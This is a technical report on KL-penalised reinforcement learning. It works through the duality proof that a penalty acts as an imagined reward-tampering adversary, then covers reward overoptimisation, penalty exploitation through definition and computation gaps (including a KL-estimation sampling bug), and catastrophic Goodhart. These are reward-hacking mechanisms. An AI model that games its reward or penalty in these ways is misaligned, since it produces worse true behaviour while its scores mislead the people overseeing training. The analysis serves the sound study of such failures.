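# Penalties as Imagined Adversaries and Penalties as Targets of Exploitation: Two Claims about Regularised Reinforcement Learning

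## Rewards, penalties and the two claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage some kind of behaviour or change. The most common penalty grows as the system's behaviour moves away from that of an earlier version that people trust. Researchers also call such a penalty a regulariser.

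AI safety researchers make two claims about these penalties. The first is a theorem that maximising reward minus a penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an imaginary opponent who tampers with the rewards, so the trained system is robust to some errors in them. The second is a warning that an optimiser will find gaps in the penalty itself and exploit them to gain reward. Because both claims are about penalties and both are described using the word "adversary", a reader can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

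### Rewards and their errors

A policy, written π, is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and it assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the model itself. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser searches for a policy with a high expected reward, E[r], which is the average reward over the actions the policy produces.

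Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls the proxy reward. The paper calls the function that would capture the intended goal the ground truth reward, or true reward for short. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual example, the proxy is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's judgements to predict which responses they would rate highly.

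The reward error of a behaviour is its proxy reward minus its true reward. A large error does little harm while the policy rarely produces the behaviour. But training makes overrated behaviours more frequent because they are overrated. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named overoptimisation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its signs in language models: repeated text, sudden switches of language, large numbers of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

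### The KL penalty

The standard countermeasure needs a reference policy, π0, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It also needs a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from π0. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = the sum over actions a of π(a) · log[π(a)/π0(a)]

In words, it is the average of log(π/π0) over the actions that π takes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

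Suppose a chatbot can answer either plainly or with many emojis. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide to the company's software for training language models, mentions emojis among the things a model may overproduce to get a higher score from a reward model. The reference policy answers plainly 90% of the time and with emojis 10% of the time. If training moves the chatbot to an even split, the plain answers contribute 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and the emoji answers contribute 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, so the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. The total is never negative, even though single terms can be. A policy that always used emojis would have a divergence of 2.30 nats. If the reference policy never used emojis, any use of them would make the divergence infinite.

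That last property makes KL attractive for safety. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that KL becomes large when a policy takes up an action that the reference policy almost never took, whereas other measures of distance can stay small.

The penalised objective is then to maximise

E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π0)

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much each nat costs. Most papers on language models write this weight as β, while some theoretical papers write it as 1/β, so a large β can mean a strong penalty in one place and a weak one in another. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations used a KL penalty as of 2026. It isn't universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without one, and describes the penalty as "a last-resort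 hedge" that limits how much damage a bad proxy can do and leaves the proxy as bad as before.

The objective has an exact solution, in which each action's probability is proportional to π0(a) · exp(r(a)/λ). Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 1 to a plain answer and 2 to an emoji answer, while their true rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy for each penalty weight is as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Emoji answers | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
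|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.86 | 0.14 | 1.58 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.30 |

### What each claim asserts

This report calls the theorem the robustness claim. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret the penalised objective as a game between the agent and "an imagined adversary that modifies the reward function". The adversary is a mathematical fiction that no program plays during training, and the interpretation doesn't require anyone to believe that real tampering is taking place. The game is equivalent to the penalised objective by convex duality, a standard way of rewriting one optimisation problem as another.

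The game guarantees the agent a minimum expected score under every altered reward function in a particular collection, the robust set. That minimum is E[r] − λ · KL, calculated with the original reward. In the chatbot example with λ = 1, it is 1.23 − 0.07, or 1.16. The adversary's most damaging move is to cut the reward for emojis from 2 to 1.16, but the rules of the game then require it to raise the reward for plain answers from 1 to 1.16. Both ways of answering now score 1.16, so the policy's expected score equals the guaranteed minimum. The policy is cautious in that it still answers plainly 77% of the time, although the proxy gives emojis a higher reward.

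The guarantee covers only rewards in the robust set. The true reward in the example, which gives zero for emojis, lies outside that set, and the policy's true score of 0.77 is well below 1.16. The policy is therefore hedged only against certain reward errors, whose size and shape depend on λ, π0 and the policy itself.

The exploitation claim starts from a different worry, that the penalty subtracted by the training code may not track what designers want to discourage, such as untrustworthy behaviour or large side effects. Training responds only to the computed penalty, so if some behaviour earns a high reward and a low penalty while doing what the designers feared, optimisation will favour it. This outcome is called penalty exploitation.

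Here the optimiser is a real algorithm that exploits the penalty, and it doesn't need to be clever or have intentions to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this point about "helper" systems, which are models, such as reward models, that help to train another model. When a helper supplies the training signal, exploiting it is part of what the main system is trained to do, and the attacker may be just stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. The paper is not about penalties in particular, but its reasoning also applies to a KL penalty, because the penalty is part of the same objective as the reward and the reference model that defines it is also a helper.

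The two claims are compatible. The robustness claim is about errors in the reward, with the penalty taken as given, whereas the exploitation claim is about errors in the penalty. The theorem can therefore hold even if a particular penalty has gaps.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a team trains a model with a penalty, and the model gets a very high proxy reward but behaves badly. Three different things could have happened, so it may be wrong to say that the model "got around" the penalty.

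The penalty may have been sound but too weak. In the table above, the policy at λ = 0.25 gives emoji answers 86% of the time, even though the penalty correctly measures departure from the right reference policy. The proxy's reward for emojis outweighs the penalty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) studies a somewhat richer case, a small model that allows exact calculation, in which the proxy overrates some rare, low-quality outputs. The reference policy has a true reward of 0.31. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises to about 0.67, then overoptimisation lowers it to about 0.40 at λ = 0.05, without any exploitation of the penalty.

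A stronger penalty would have helped in both examples, but it does not always work. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed error, where extreme reward errors are common enough that the average of exp(error/λ) is infinite for every λ. They find that a KL penalty does not solve the problem in this case, although the penalty is again measured correctly.

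A definition gap is a different fault, in which the penalty measures the wrong thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. To stop a robot from having large side effects, one might penalise its "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how much its actions could control its surroundings. But empowerment measures precision of control and ignores the size of the consequences. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty could also reward destruction, since smashing a vase lowers the robot's empowerment by removing the option of smashing it later.

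KL penalties can also have definition gaps. Cohen and colleagues consider a reference policy that predicts how trusted people would act, which is roughly what a pretrained language model does. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the predictor has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people. The formula is applied correctly, but with the wrong policy as π0. The robustness theorem still holds, because it applies to any reference policy, trustworthy or not.

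Some cases are hard to classify. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies a training method that rewards a model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The method's KL penalty is a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words), and a solution contains many tokens of reasoning but only a few of answer. The model can therefore gain agreement with the smallest penalty by making its answers uniform and leaving its reasoning alone. The paper supports this with a short argument about the size of the penalty. Whether this is a definition gap depends on what the penalty was for, which nobody can determine from the formula alone. The penalty measured the right thing but was too weak if the designers wanted to limit the total change in the text, whereas it measured the wrong thing if they wanted to stop the answers from collapsing into one.

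In a computation gap, the penalty is right but the code computes it incorrectly. Language models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so the code samples responses from the policy and averages log π − log π0. This average is an unbiased estimate only if the samples come from π. Hugging Face warns that common text-generation settings break this condition. One of them, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step.

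Suppose the chatbot's software always outputs the likelier of the two answers, and training flattens the policy from 90/10 to 60/40. The chatbot still answers plainly every time, and each time the code records log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 as the estimated divergence, although the true divergence is 0.31 nats. Subtracting this negative penalty adds 0.41λ to the reward, so the policy is rewarded for moving away from the reference. Hugging Face observes that a bug like this can be much easier to exploit than the reward is to learn. The robustness theorem no longer describes such a run, because the quantity being subtracted is not a KL divergence.

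A penalty can be exploited only if there is a definition gap or a computation gap. Raising λ is a sensible response to a weak penalty, but with a definition gap it enforces the wrong measure more strictly, and with the sampling bug described above it increases the bonus.

### Who is the adversary?

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* argues that the penalty makes a policy more robust, and it says in its introduction that the adversary is imagined. Much of the confusion comes from the word "adversary" in the title, which refers to the penalty. Someone who read only the title might well conclude that penalties are dangerous, or that the model is fighting them.

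A slide in *Adversarial Policies*, a talk by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, reads: "An RL algorithm optimizing a reward model is an adversary for the reward model!" The slide doesn't mention a penalty. Amodei and colleagues similarly wrote that a machine-learning system has, in some sense, an adversarial relationship with its reward function. Both remarks closely resemble the exploitation claim, but with the reward as the target instead of the penalty.

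John_Maxwell (2019) appears to contradict them in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post denies that Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, involves an adversary. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an adversary. Maxwell reserves the word for an outside party who picks inputs on which an AI does badly, and notes that under Goodhart's law the AI itself picks an input to maximise something. Gleave's slide calls that process an adversary. Neither author is discussing the fictional opponent in the duality theorem, and neither confuses the two claims.

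The word has other uses that are even closer to the KL penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) deliberately introduces an adversary to correct the reward for uncertainty. The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, and a KL term penalises it for departing from the designers' beliefs. With that term's coefficient set to 1, the paper's formula gives a response whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 a value of 0.57, below its average reward of 1. This KL term compares two beliefs about rewards, whereas the ordinary penalty compares two policies, and the paper warns that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide". Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also connect KL penalties with robustness to an adversary, but their adversary corrupts the policy's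 inputs, such as sensor readings, not the rewards.

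## Proofs that a penalty acts as an imagined adversary

The proof of the robustness claim rewrites the KL penalty as the maximum of an expression over all possible changes to the reward. Subtracting this maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negated expression, which can be read as the result of an opponent choosing the reward change that is worst for the agent. The derivation below follows Brekelmans and colleagues, with λ in place of their 1/β.

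This section uses one small example throughout. An agent chooses once between two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The reference policy π0 takes each action with probability 0.5, and λ = 1. The best policy is proportional to π0 · exp(r/λ), so it takes A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.111 nats, so the penalised objective is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620.

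### Turning the penalty into a maximum

The main tool is the convex conjugate. For a function f of one number x, the conjugate is

f*(y) = the maximum over x of [x·y − f(x)]

On a graph, this is the greatest height by which the straight line x·y rises above the curve f. If f is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, then taking the conjugate twice returns the original function:

f(x) = the maximum over y of [x·y − f*(y)]

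This holds because, for each fixed y, x·y − f*(y) is a straight line in x that touches the curve from below, and a convex curve is the upper edge of all such lines.

To apply this to the penalty, let x be the probability π(a) of one action, and write Δr(a) for the other variable. The action's contribution to the penalty is

λ · [π(a) · log(π(a)/π0(a)) − π(a) + π0(a)]

The last two terms simplify the algebra. They cancel in the total, because the probabilities in each policy sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the maximum in the conjugate occurs at π(a) = π0(a) · exp(Δr(a)/λ), and substituting this back gives a conjugate of λ · π0(a) · [exp(Δr(a)/λ) − 1]. Summing over actions and taking the conjugate a second time gives

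λ · KL(π‖π0) = the maximum over Δr of { Σ π·Δr − λ · [Σ π0·exp(Δr/λ) − 1] }

The maximum occurs at Δr = λ · log(π/π0). In the example, that is +0.380 for A and −0.620 for B, and the expression in braces comes to 0.111, which is the KL divergence. Other choices give less. Setting both changes to zero gives 0, and setting them to 0.5 for A and 0 for B gives 0.041.

### The game and its rules

Putting this form of the penalty into the objective turns the maximum into a minimum:

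E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π0) = the minimum over Δr of { Σ π·(r − Δr) + λ · [Σ π0·exp(Δr/λ) − 1] }

Δr can now be read as the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward for each action, where a negative value means that the adversary raises it. The agent picks π to make the right-hand side as large as possible, and the adversary, who sees π, picks Δr to make it as small as possible. The first term is the agent's expected reward after the tampering. The second is the amount that the adversary must add to the agent's total for choosing that Δr.

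The adversary is limited by the loss it takes when it lowers a reward. Suppose the agent uses the 0.731/0.269 policy. Lowering the reward for A by 1 takes 0.73 from the agent, but the adversary loses 0.5 · (e − 1) = 0.86. Lowering it by 3 takes 2.19 from the agent, but the adversary loses 9.54. Because the adversary's loss grows exponentially with the size of the cut, large cuts to the reward for an action that the reference policy often takes are not worth making.

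Raising a reward helps the agent but also counts in the adversary's favour. The adversary's best move is to cut the reward for A by 0.380, which counts 0.231 against it, and to raise the reward for B by 0.620, which counts 0.231 in its favour. These two amounts cancel, and both actions now have a reward of 0.620.

The price is zero at the adversary's best move against any policy, because Σ π0·exp(Δr/λ) then equals Σ π, which is 1. It is therefore possible to replace the price with a rule. The adversary pays nothing, but in each state it must choose a change that satisfies

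Σ π0·exp(Δr/λ) ≤ 1

For any change that obeys this rule, the term that the original game adds to the agent's total for that change is zero or negative. Removing the term therefore leaves the agent with at least the original total, which is never below the penalised value. The adversary's best move also obeys the rule, and it reduces the agent's total to exactly the penalised value. In the example, 0.5·exp(0.380) + 0.5·exp(−0.620) = 0.731 + 0.269 = 1, so the move lies exactly at the limit.

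The robust set therefore contains every altered reward function r − Δr whose changes satisfy the rule, and the policy earns at least the penalised value under each of them. The argument does not assume that π is optimal, so the guarantee also holds for a half-trained policy. Training to the optimum makes the guaranteed minimum as high as possible.

Suppose the reward for A is 0.5 instead of 1. The new rewards are in the robust set only if the reward for B is at least 1.046. At exactly 1.046, the policy earns 0.647, which is above the guaranteed 0.620. If the reward for B stays at 0, the sum in the rule is 1.32, so the guarantee does not apply, and the policy earns only 0.366.

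The rule has several consequences that are easy to miss:

- The adversary can never lower every reward in a state at once. It has to pay for each cut with a rise somewhere else.
- The largest possible cut to an action is λ · log(1/π0(a)). With λ = 1, that is 0.69 for an action the reference policy takes half the time and 6.9 for an action it takes once in a thousand times. A cut of 5 to the rare action requires a rise of only 0.16 in the reward for everything else, so the hedge covers much larger errors on actions that the reference policy seldom takes.
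- A larger λ makes the robust set bigger but the guaranteed minimum lower. With λ = 2, cutting A by 0.5 requires B to rise by only 0.668, and the best policy's guaranteed minimum falls from 0.620 to 0.562.
- The rule does not contain π. With a KL penalty, the robust set is the same for every policy, and the policy only determines which reward in the set is the worst.

### Why the agent becomes indifferent

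It is no coincidence that both altered rewards equal 0.620. The table shows the adversary's best reply to four policies in the example.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Altered reward for A | Altered reward for B | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |
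| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | no upper limit | 0.307 |

If the agent shifts a little probability from B to A, the penalised objective changes at a rate equal to the altered reward for A minus the altered reward for B. With an even split, this difference is 1, so the agent gains by taking A more often. When the agent takes A 90% of the time, the difference is −1.197, so it gains by taking A less often. At the best policy, no small shift improves the objective, so the two altered rewards must be equal and the agent is indifferent between A and B.

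This is a familiar feature of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who randomises between two actions at equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, or it would drop the worse one. The probabilities still matter, because if the agent switched to always taking A, the adversary would cut the reward for A to 0.307.

In a problem with many steps, an action also affects which states come next. Let V(s) be the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards after subtracting penalties. Let Q(s,a) be the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state, where discounting gives later rewards less weight. The difference Q − V is called the advantage of the action. The best policy has the same form as before, with Q in place of r:

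π(a) = π0(a) · exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ]

Taking logarithms gives λ · log(π/π0) = Q − V. The left-hand side is the adversary's best choice of Δr, so at the optimum Δr equals the advantage. In the example, V is 0.620, so the advantages are 1 − 0.620 = 0.380 for A and 0 − 0.620 = −0.620 for B. The adversary therefore subtracts 0.380 from A's Q and adds 0.620 to B's, which leaves Q − Δr = V for both actions.

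The adversary's best move matches the advantage only for the best policy. Against any other policy, its best move is still λ · log(π/π0), but this no longer cancels the advantages, so the altered rewards in the table are unequal.

### How the theorem developed

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, studied a single decision by an agent with limited resources, who starts from a prior policy and can't evaluate every option. In this setting, the KL term penalises information processing. They proved that the penalised problem has the same solution as a game against an "imaginary adversary" who incurs an exponential penalty, and they proved the indifference result. They also pointed out that one can treat a sequence of decisions as a single choice of policy at the start, although this hides what happens at each step.

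Their formulas differ slightly from those above because they omit the factor of λ in front of the price. This adds λ · log λ to each of the adversary's cuts and changes the value of the game by a constant, but the best policy stays the same. With λ = 1, the cuts are again 0.380 and −0.620. The same method works for other penalties. With no penalty, for example, the adversary cannot change the rewards.

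Later work covered multi-step problems. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) studied maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many actions, and asked why this should work when an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fully visible states always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. Part of their answer was that a random policy is harder to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also related the method to a game in which an opponent chooses the reward function.

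*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) then extended the result beyond entropy to any objective that is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This includes objectives with any convex penalty on these frequencies, as well as some forms of imitation learning, which have no reward function.

They also proved that the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward even without the penalty. This result is limited because other policies can also be optimal for that reward. In the two-action example, the worst-case reward is 0.620 for both actions, so every policy is optimal.

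Under a condition that holds for the entropy penalty, they show that the worst-case reward in each state of a multi-step problem is the state's value, V(s), minus the discounted expected value of the next state. When these rewards are summed along a path, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so on average only the value of the starting state remains. Every policy therefore earns the same average total, and the agent is again indifferent, now between whole courses of action.

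Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described the robust set explicitly for the entropy case, which neither Ortega and Lee nor Husain and colleagues had done. They also proved a weaker result about changes in the environment's dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Unlike the result about rewards, it gives a lower bound instead of an equality. It also requires positive rewards and applies when the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original reward and a term for the randomness of the environment. An engineer who only adds an entropy bonus to the usual reward doesn't get this guarantee for that reward.

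All of this work starts with a penalty and finds the adversary. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, instead start with the set of reward errors that a designer is worried about and calculate the penalty that protects against it. This penalty is the largest loss that any error in the set can cause the policy. If the set is a ball of radius α around the original reward, the penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities.

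In the two-action example, a ball of radius 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5 for always taking A. Always taking A is still the best policy and guarantees a reward of at least 0.5, because no reward function in the ball makes B better than A. The KL penalty leads the agent to randomise in the same problem because the adversary it implies can make B the better action. Whether caution requires randomness therefore depends on which reward errors the designer wants to guard against.

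The equivalence also saves computing time. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving the adversary's problem directly, and got the same values. Their test allowed errors in both the rewards and the environment's dynamics. For errors in the dynamics, the required penalty depends on the value function as well as the policy, so an ordinary KL penalty is not enough.

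Derman and colleagues also gave a set of reward changes that reproduces the KL penalty. In that set, the adversary can lower the reward for each action by at most λ · log(π/π0), and where this number is negative, it must raise the reward by at least the number's absolute value. In the example, both altered rewards must be at least 0.620. The worst case is the same as before, but the set changes whenever the policy does, and it excludes the original reward because B's reward of 0 is below 0.620.

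Brekelmans and colleagues brought these results together. Their robust set for KL contains the one from Derman and colleagues and is larger, because it allows trade-offs between actions. The larger set includes the original reward, for which all the changes are zero and the sum in the rule is exactly 1, and the case above in which A falls to 0.5 and B rises to 1.046. The guaranteed minimum is still 0.620, so the larger set gives a stronger theorem.

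They also proved that the adversary's best move equals the advantage, and they extended the analysis to α-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. With some of these divergences, the agent never takes certain actions. Indifference can then fail, because the altered reward for an action it never takes may be lower than for the actions it does take.

### Why entropy and KL penalties have different robust sets

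The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π·log π, is highest when the policy takes all actions equally often. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, then

KL(π‖π0) = log n − H(π)

Subtracting λ · KL and adding λ · H therefore give objectives that differ by the constant λ · log n. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so both methods produce the 0.731/0.269 policy in the two-action example. But it does change the value of the objective, which is what the guarantee is about.

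The entropy of the policy in the example is 0.582, so the entropy objective is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. Applying the same duality argument to this objective gives a rule without the reference policy:

Σ exp(Δr/λ) ≤ 1

The adversary's best move is now Δr = λ · log π, which is −0.313 for A and −1.313 for B. Both altered rewards equal 1.313, so the agent is again indifferent between A and B, but this adversary has raised both rewards. The original reward isn't in the set, since leaving both rewards alone makes the sum 2. Under the original reward the policy earns 0.731, which is below the minimum of 1.313 over the set.

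This explains why Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum entropy reinforcement learning is not robust for the reward function it trains on. Their theorem also gives the adversary a budget, ε, which they describe as positive. But the equality requires ε to be zero, because in a single decision a budget of ε would lower the worst case by exactly ε. Brekelmans and colleagues use the zero-budget form, which is the rule above.

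Brekelmans and colleagues find the conclusions from the entropy version unsatisfactory. The worst case only increases rewards, whereas designers usually worry that some behaviour is worth less than the proxy reward suggests. A stronger penalty also appears to make the policy less robust. If both rewards rise by the same amount, the smallest rise the rule permits is 0.693 at λ = 1 and 1.386 at λ = 2, so the set moves further from the original reward as λ grows. Including the reference policy removes both problems, because the set then always contains the original reward and expands around it.

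The entropy theorem is still correct. Subtracting λ · log n from every reward in its set gives exactly the KL set, and subtracting it from the theorem's guarantee gives the KL guarantee, here 1.313 − 0.693 = 0.620. Both theorems describe the same policy, which earns the same amount under any given reward function whichever penalty produced it.

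## Limits of the robustness guarantee

The guarantee does not apply when the true reward lies outside the robust set, as it does in the chatbot example. Another version of the guarantee holds for any true reward, but it has an extra term that depends on the reward error and is infinite for some kinds of error.

### A guarantee about the true reward

Let X be the reward error, so that the true reward of each action is r − X. If X obeyed the adversary's rule, Σ π0·exp(X/λ) ≤ 1, the true reward would be in the robust set and the guarantee would apply directly. Often X breaks the rule, but subtracting a large enough constant from it fixes this. The smallest constant that works is

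c = λ · log E_π0[exp(X/λ)]

where E_π0 is the average over the actions of the reference policy. The change X − c makes the sum in the rule exactly 1, so the reward r − X + c, which is the true reward plus c, belongs to the robust set. The policy therefore earns at least E[r] − λ·KL under it. Moving c to the other side gives

E[true reward] ≥ E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π0) − λ · log E_π0[exp(X/λ)]

This derivation is this report's own, as are the worked examples below unless they cite a source. It rests on a standard inequality, which *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) states as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] for any bounded function f. Setting f to X/λ gives the same bound. The closest published result for language models, in Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*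 (2024), is an upper bound instead of a lower bound. It limits how much the true reward can improve when the proxy overrates the responses that a policy trained on the true reward would give.

In the chatbot example, X is 0 for plain answers and 2 for emoji answers. The bound for the best policy at each penalty weight is as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | E[r] − λ·KL | Error term | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
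|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.159 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 1.247 | 0.925 | 0.322 | 0.549 |
| 0.25 | 1.462 | 1.425 | 0.037 | 0.142 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but its lower bound on the true reward is always below 0.90, the true reward of the untrained reference policy. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that training improves the true reward.

The error term does not contain π, so for a fixed λ, the policy that maximises the penalised objective also has the highest guaranteed true reward, whatever the errors are. Designers can find this policy without knowing X, but they need to know something about X to work out how strong the guarantee is or to choose λ well.

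If the error under π0 is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error term is σ²/(2λ). With σ = 1, the term is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 0.1.

A policy can be good even when the error term is large. Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent under π0, and that both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At λ = 0.1, the best policy has an expected proxy reward of 20, a penalty of 10 and an error term of 5. Its guaranteed true reward is therefore 20 − 10 − 5 = 5, but its actual true reward is 10.

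Choosing a different λ can also tighten the bound a little, because the bound holds for every positive λ, not only the one used in training. With normal errors, the best λ gives a total deduction of σ·√(2·KL), which is 14.1 here instead of 15. Mroueh proves the same square-root limit on how far any reward can rise, provided the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

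A rare error can dominate the error term because the term averages an exponential. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one output, which it overrates by 20 and which the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. The average error is only 0.00002, but the error term at λ = 1 is 6.2. If every other output has a reward of zero, the best policy produces the overrated one 99.8% of the time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure an error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has a low error on its data but produces a policy that falls far short of the best achievable one. The paper attributes the mismatch mainly to the shift in behaviour that optimisation causes.

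### When the error term is infinite

Kwa and colleagues call the distribution of X heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Formally, exp(t·x) · P(X > x) must go to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. The average of exp(X/λ) is then infinite for every λ, so the bound guarantees only that the true reward is above minus infinity.

The error term is the least upper bound, over all policies, of E[X] − λ·KL, which is a policy's gain from reward errors minus the penalty. When the term is infinite, there are policies with arbitrarily large net gains, so a better proof would not restore the guarantee.

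Suppose that under π0 the probability of an error of at least x is x^−2, for every x above 1. One output in a hundred then has an error of 10 or more, and the average error is only 2. Outputs with an error of at least a million have a total probability of 10^−12. Now consider a policy that produces these outputs with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves exactly like π0. Its KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10^−12) + 0.999 · log(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

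The change raises the average error by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. With λ = 1, the penalty for this change is 0.02. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2, and a rise of 1,000 would require a divergence of 500,000 nats.

A larger λ makes this particular policy unprofitable, but there is always another one further out in the tail.

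| Error of at least | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−12 | 10^−3 | 0.020 | at least 1,000 |
| 10^9 | 10^−18 | 10^−6 | 0.000027 | at least 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 10^−24 | 10^−9 | 0.000000033 | at least 1,000 |

With λ at one million, the policy in the top row would incur a penalty of about 20,000 to achieve its gain, but the policy in the middle row would incur only 27.

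The fault here is entirely in the reward, so this is not penalty exploitation. The reference policy is the intended one, and the KL divergence is exact. The penalty is small because the policy really is close to π0, and in the top row the two behave identically 99.9% of the time. The penalty fails to contain the reward error because a tiny change in behaviour is enough to gain an enormous amount of erroneous reward.

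### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

Their proof follows the same pattern as the table. It raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

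They then extend the result from distributions of reward to policies. Their setting fits a language model because each new token changes the text deterministically and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The effect on the true reward depends on its own tail. If a quantity is light-tailed under π0, a small KL divergence from π0 can change its average only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their divergence goes to zero, while their true reward approaches a value no higher than π0's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

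The name overstates the theorem about low-KL policies, which shows that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies. The theorem about low-KL policies establishes only the weak law.

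Kwa and colleagues have a positive result for light-tailed errors. Suppose the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Then the true reward of the best penalised policy goes to infinity as λ goes to zero.

The best policy weights each output by exp(r/λ), which equals exp(true reward/λ) · exp(X/λ). If X is independent of the true reward, the factor containing X does not affect the distribution of the true reward, so the policy earns as much true reward as it would if trained on the true reward with the same λ. But a best policy exists only if the average of exp(r/λ) is finite. The usual definition of "light-tailed" includes exponential distributions, for which this average is finite only when λ is large enough. Taking λ to zero therefore requires tails thinner than those of an exponential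 distribution.

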